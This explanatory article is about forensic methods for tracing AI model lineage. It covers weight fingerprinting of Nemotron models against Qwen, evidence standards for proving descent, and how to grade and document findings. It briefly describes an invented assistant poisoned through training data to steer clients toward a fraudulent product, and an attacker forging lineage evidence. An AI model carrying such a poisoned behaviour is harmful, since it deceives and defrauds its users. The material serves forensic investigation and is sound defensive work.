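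Cisco's method combines five measures of a model's weights into one score. VAIL's method feeds fixed tokens into a model, calculates a linear approximation of how the model turns them into scores for the next token, and uses the sizes of that approximation's eigenvalues as a fingerprint. For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted how many of the most similar models in a catalogue were Qwen models. Cisco used the nearest 15 of 184 models, and VAIL the nearest 100 of 1,159. The enrichment is Qwen's share of these neighbours divided by its share of the catalogue, so a value of 1 means Qwen is equally common in both.

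| | Cisco: Qwen share | Enrichment | VAIL: Qwen share | Enrichment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole catalogue | 12.0% | 1.00 | 14.9% | 1.00 |
| Near Nemotron models built on Qwen | 20.9% | 1.74 | 28.1% | 1.89 |
| Near those built on NVIDIA's own models | 11.9% | 0.99 | 20.4% | 1.37 |
| Near those built on Llama | 0.0% | 0.00 | 3.9% | 0.26 |
| Near all Nemotron models | 15.3% | 1.27 | 21.7% | 1.46 |
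| Near Google's models | 9.7% | 0.81 | 14.9% | 1.00 |
| Near Meta's models | 3.6% | 0.30 | 2.2% | 0.15 |

Both methods put the three Nemotron groups in the expected order. The researchers shuffled the group labels 100,000 times to see how often chance would produce an ordering at least as strong. The reported p-values imply that this never happened with Cisco's data and happened once with VAIL's. The combined result for all Nemotron models was weaker. Cisco's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.99 to 1.56, so the true enrichment could be 1.

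These group averages don't help much in classifying a single model. In Cisco's catalogue, an average of about three of the 15 nearest neighbours were Qwen models, compared with a little under two expected by chance. The number ranged from one to five both for Nemotron models built on Qwen and for those built on NVIDIA's own weights, so a Nemotron model with five Qwen neighbours could belong to either group. An enrichment of 1.74 also doesn't mean that descent from Qwen is 1.74 times as likely.

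Chang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The results depend on which models are in the catalogues, and the family labels depend on public documents that may be incomplete. Some of the Nemotron models are closely related, and 16 of the 27 Qwen-based models in VAIL's list come from three series. These models aren't fully separate observations, so the p-values are probably too small. The Google and Meta models have no documented Qwen weights, but the researchers did not verify that they were independent.

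VAIL also found more Qwen neighbours than expected for models built on NVIDIA's own weights, while Cisco did not. NVIDIA has used Qwen to generate training text, so VAIL's method may be detecting imitation as well as inherited weights. The researchers say they can't tell from their data whether the discrepancy comes from imitation or from differences between the catalogues or methods.

Both companies make tools for this kind of work, so they have an interest in showing that a publisher's name isn't enough to identify a model's origin. One of the researchers, Manish Shah, is VAIL's co-founder and chief executive, according to an interview by Resilient Cyber. But the main fact here comes from NVIDIA's own documents, and the researchers make fairly modest claims for their tools.

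### When similar weights are enough

Chang and colleagues apply the standard of evidence in Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution. It accepts three kinds of evidence that one model descends from another:

- documents from the publisher that name the parent and explain how the publisher derived the model from it
- verification of the checkpoints by matching hashes, comparing layers or running a script that reproduces the derivation
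- an authoritative outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited

The researchers read this standard to mean that statistical similarity alone does not establish descent, even when it comes from the weights. Cisco describes a fingerprint match as a reason to investigate further. But Cisco also lists "layer-by-layer comparison" as acceptable verification, which usually means measuring how similar the layers' weights are. The standard has no threshold for how close a layer-by-layer match must be to count as verification.

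Cisco's caution makes sense for its own tool's score. One of the five measures uses normalisation weights, and another uses how the weights' overall size varies across the layers. Similar measures failed to establish copying in the Solar and Pangu cases. In its announcement of the tool, Cisco reports four errors in 111 test pairs, all involving drastic changes such as cutting a 12-layer model to four layers. These errors appear to be missed relatives, not false matches. Even with no false matches among the 56 unrelated pairs, the true rate of false matches could be about 5%, which is too high for a search through thousands of models.

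The tool can also classify two models as related before it examines any weights, if their architecture specifications are identical. The Constitution excludes shared architecture as proof of descent, so an investigator should not rely on a result from that stage alone.

There is a good case for accepting stronger weight evidence without any documents. Cisco itself expects the weights of independent models to be essentially uncorrelated when compared directly. Shared text, tokenizers and teaching models can make two models behave alike, but don't explain why thousands of hidden units would line up in the same arbitrary order. If the test's assumptions hold, the tiny p-values that Zhu and colleagues found for descendants of Llama-2-7B practically rule out an accidental match.

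Requiring documents would also favour publishers who hide a model's parent, because they are the least likely to supply any. Requiring a widely cited analysis would not be much better. The accusation against Huawei received wide attention, but later comparisons showed that unrelated models could score even higher.

A better rule would separate general similarity scores from direct evidence of inherited weights. An investigator could accept shared ancestry from the weights alone if the test has a known and very low false-match rate, several parts of the model match, and a second method agrees. The investigator would still need dates or other records to show which model came first, because two models descended from the same base can also pass this test.

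### Writing the finding

A useful finding lets someone else repeat the comparison and see which parts of the conclusion depend on judgment. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) recommends grading each claim separately, according to what the investigator could examine. Its example is an invented financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer has the weights and training data and can trace the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm that runs the assistant has logs and can reconstruct part of what happened with medium confidence. A regulator who sees only the replies reaches a low-confidence conclusion about the cause.

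How confident an investigator can be depends partly on their access to the models, but having the weights doesn't make a poor comparison reliable. The first analysis of Solar used both models' weights but lacked the controls it needed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their procedure as a starting point that nobody has yet tested on a collection of real investigations.

For the invented email model, the finding might look like this:

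| Part | What the investigator might report |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The published model descends from the group's private checkpoint. The group probably made it. |
| Access | Full files for both models, with hashes recorded on receipt. No access to the group's computers. |
| Controls | A test chosen before seeing any scores. It found all 20 known descendants and no false matches among 200 unrelated models. |
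| Rival explanations | A leak or theft of the checkpoint; an unseen common parent; an error in the test. |
| Confidence | Shared ancestry: high. Direction: high, because a dated copy of the checkpoint is older than the published model. The group made it: 82% to 92%, given a 10% initial suspicion and 1% of other candidates with access. |
| Possible rebuttal | Evidence that more people had the checkpoint, or that someone else trained the published model. |

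The range of 82% to 92% allows for a false-match rate between zero and 1.5%. A test with a 1.5% rate would have about a 5% chance of producing no false matches in 200 trials, so a higher rate is unlikely. The range does not cover mistakes in the initial suspicion or in the estimate of who had access. The investigator should explain where those two numbers came from so that a reader who disagrees can redo the calculation.

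The investigator should also record who handled the files and when. An investigator with only query access should record every prompt and reply with its time, the settings used and the model version the service reported. Operators can change a model without notice, so a later test may examine a different one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for a verifiable, dated record that ties each reply to the exact model version that produced it, but services don't yet offer this in a standard form.

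The investigator should also consider that the accuser may be lying. *Attesting Model Lineage* (2026) describes an attacker who presents a closely related model as the parent of someone else's model and supplies forged evidence. The attacker could make such a model by fine-tuning the victim's, then claim that it came first. A comparison of the weights would correctly find that the two models are related. The investigator therefore needs a dated copy of the supposed parent from a source that the accuser doesn't control.

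The accused can answer each claim with different evidence. A developer who denies copying can produce checkpoints and logs that go back to random starting weights, as Upstage did. An older dated copy of the accused's model may settle a dispute about which model came first. Someone who accepts the match but denies making the model can produce access logs, reports of a break-in or records of who paid for the training.

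Missing records count against the accused only if the accused would normally have kept them. A company that spent months training a large model should have logs and checkpoints, but a hobbyist who spent an afternoon fine-tuning one may have deleted everything. If the accused produces records, the investigator should update the finding. For example, if the group proves it had already sent its checkpoint to several contractors, so that 5% of the other candidates could have held it, the 92% estimate falls to 69%.
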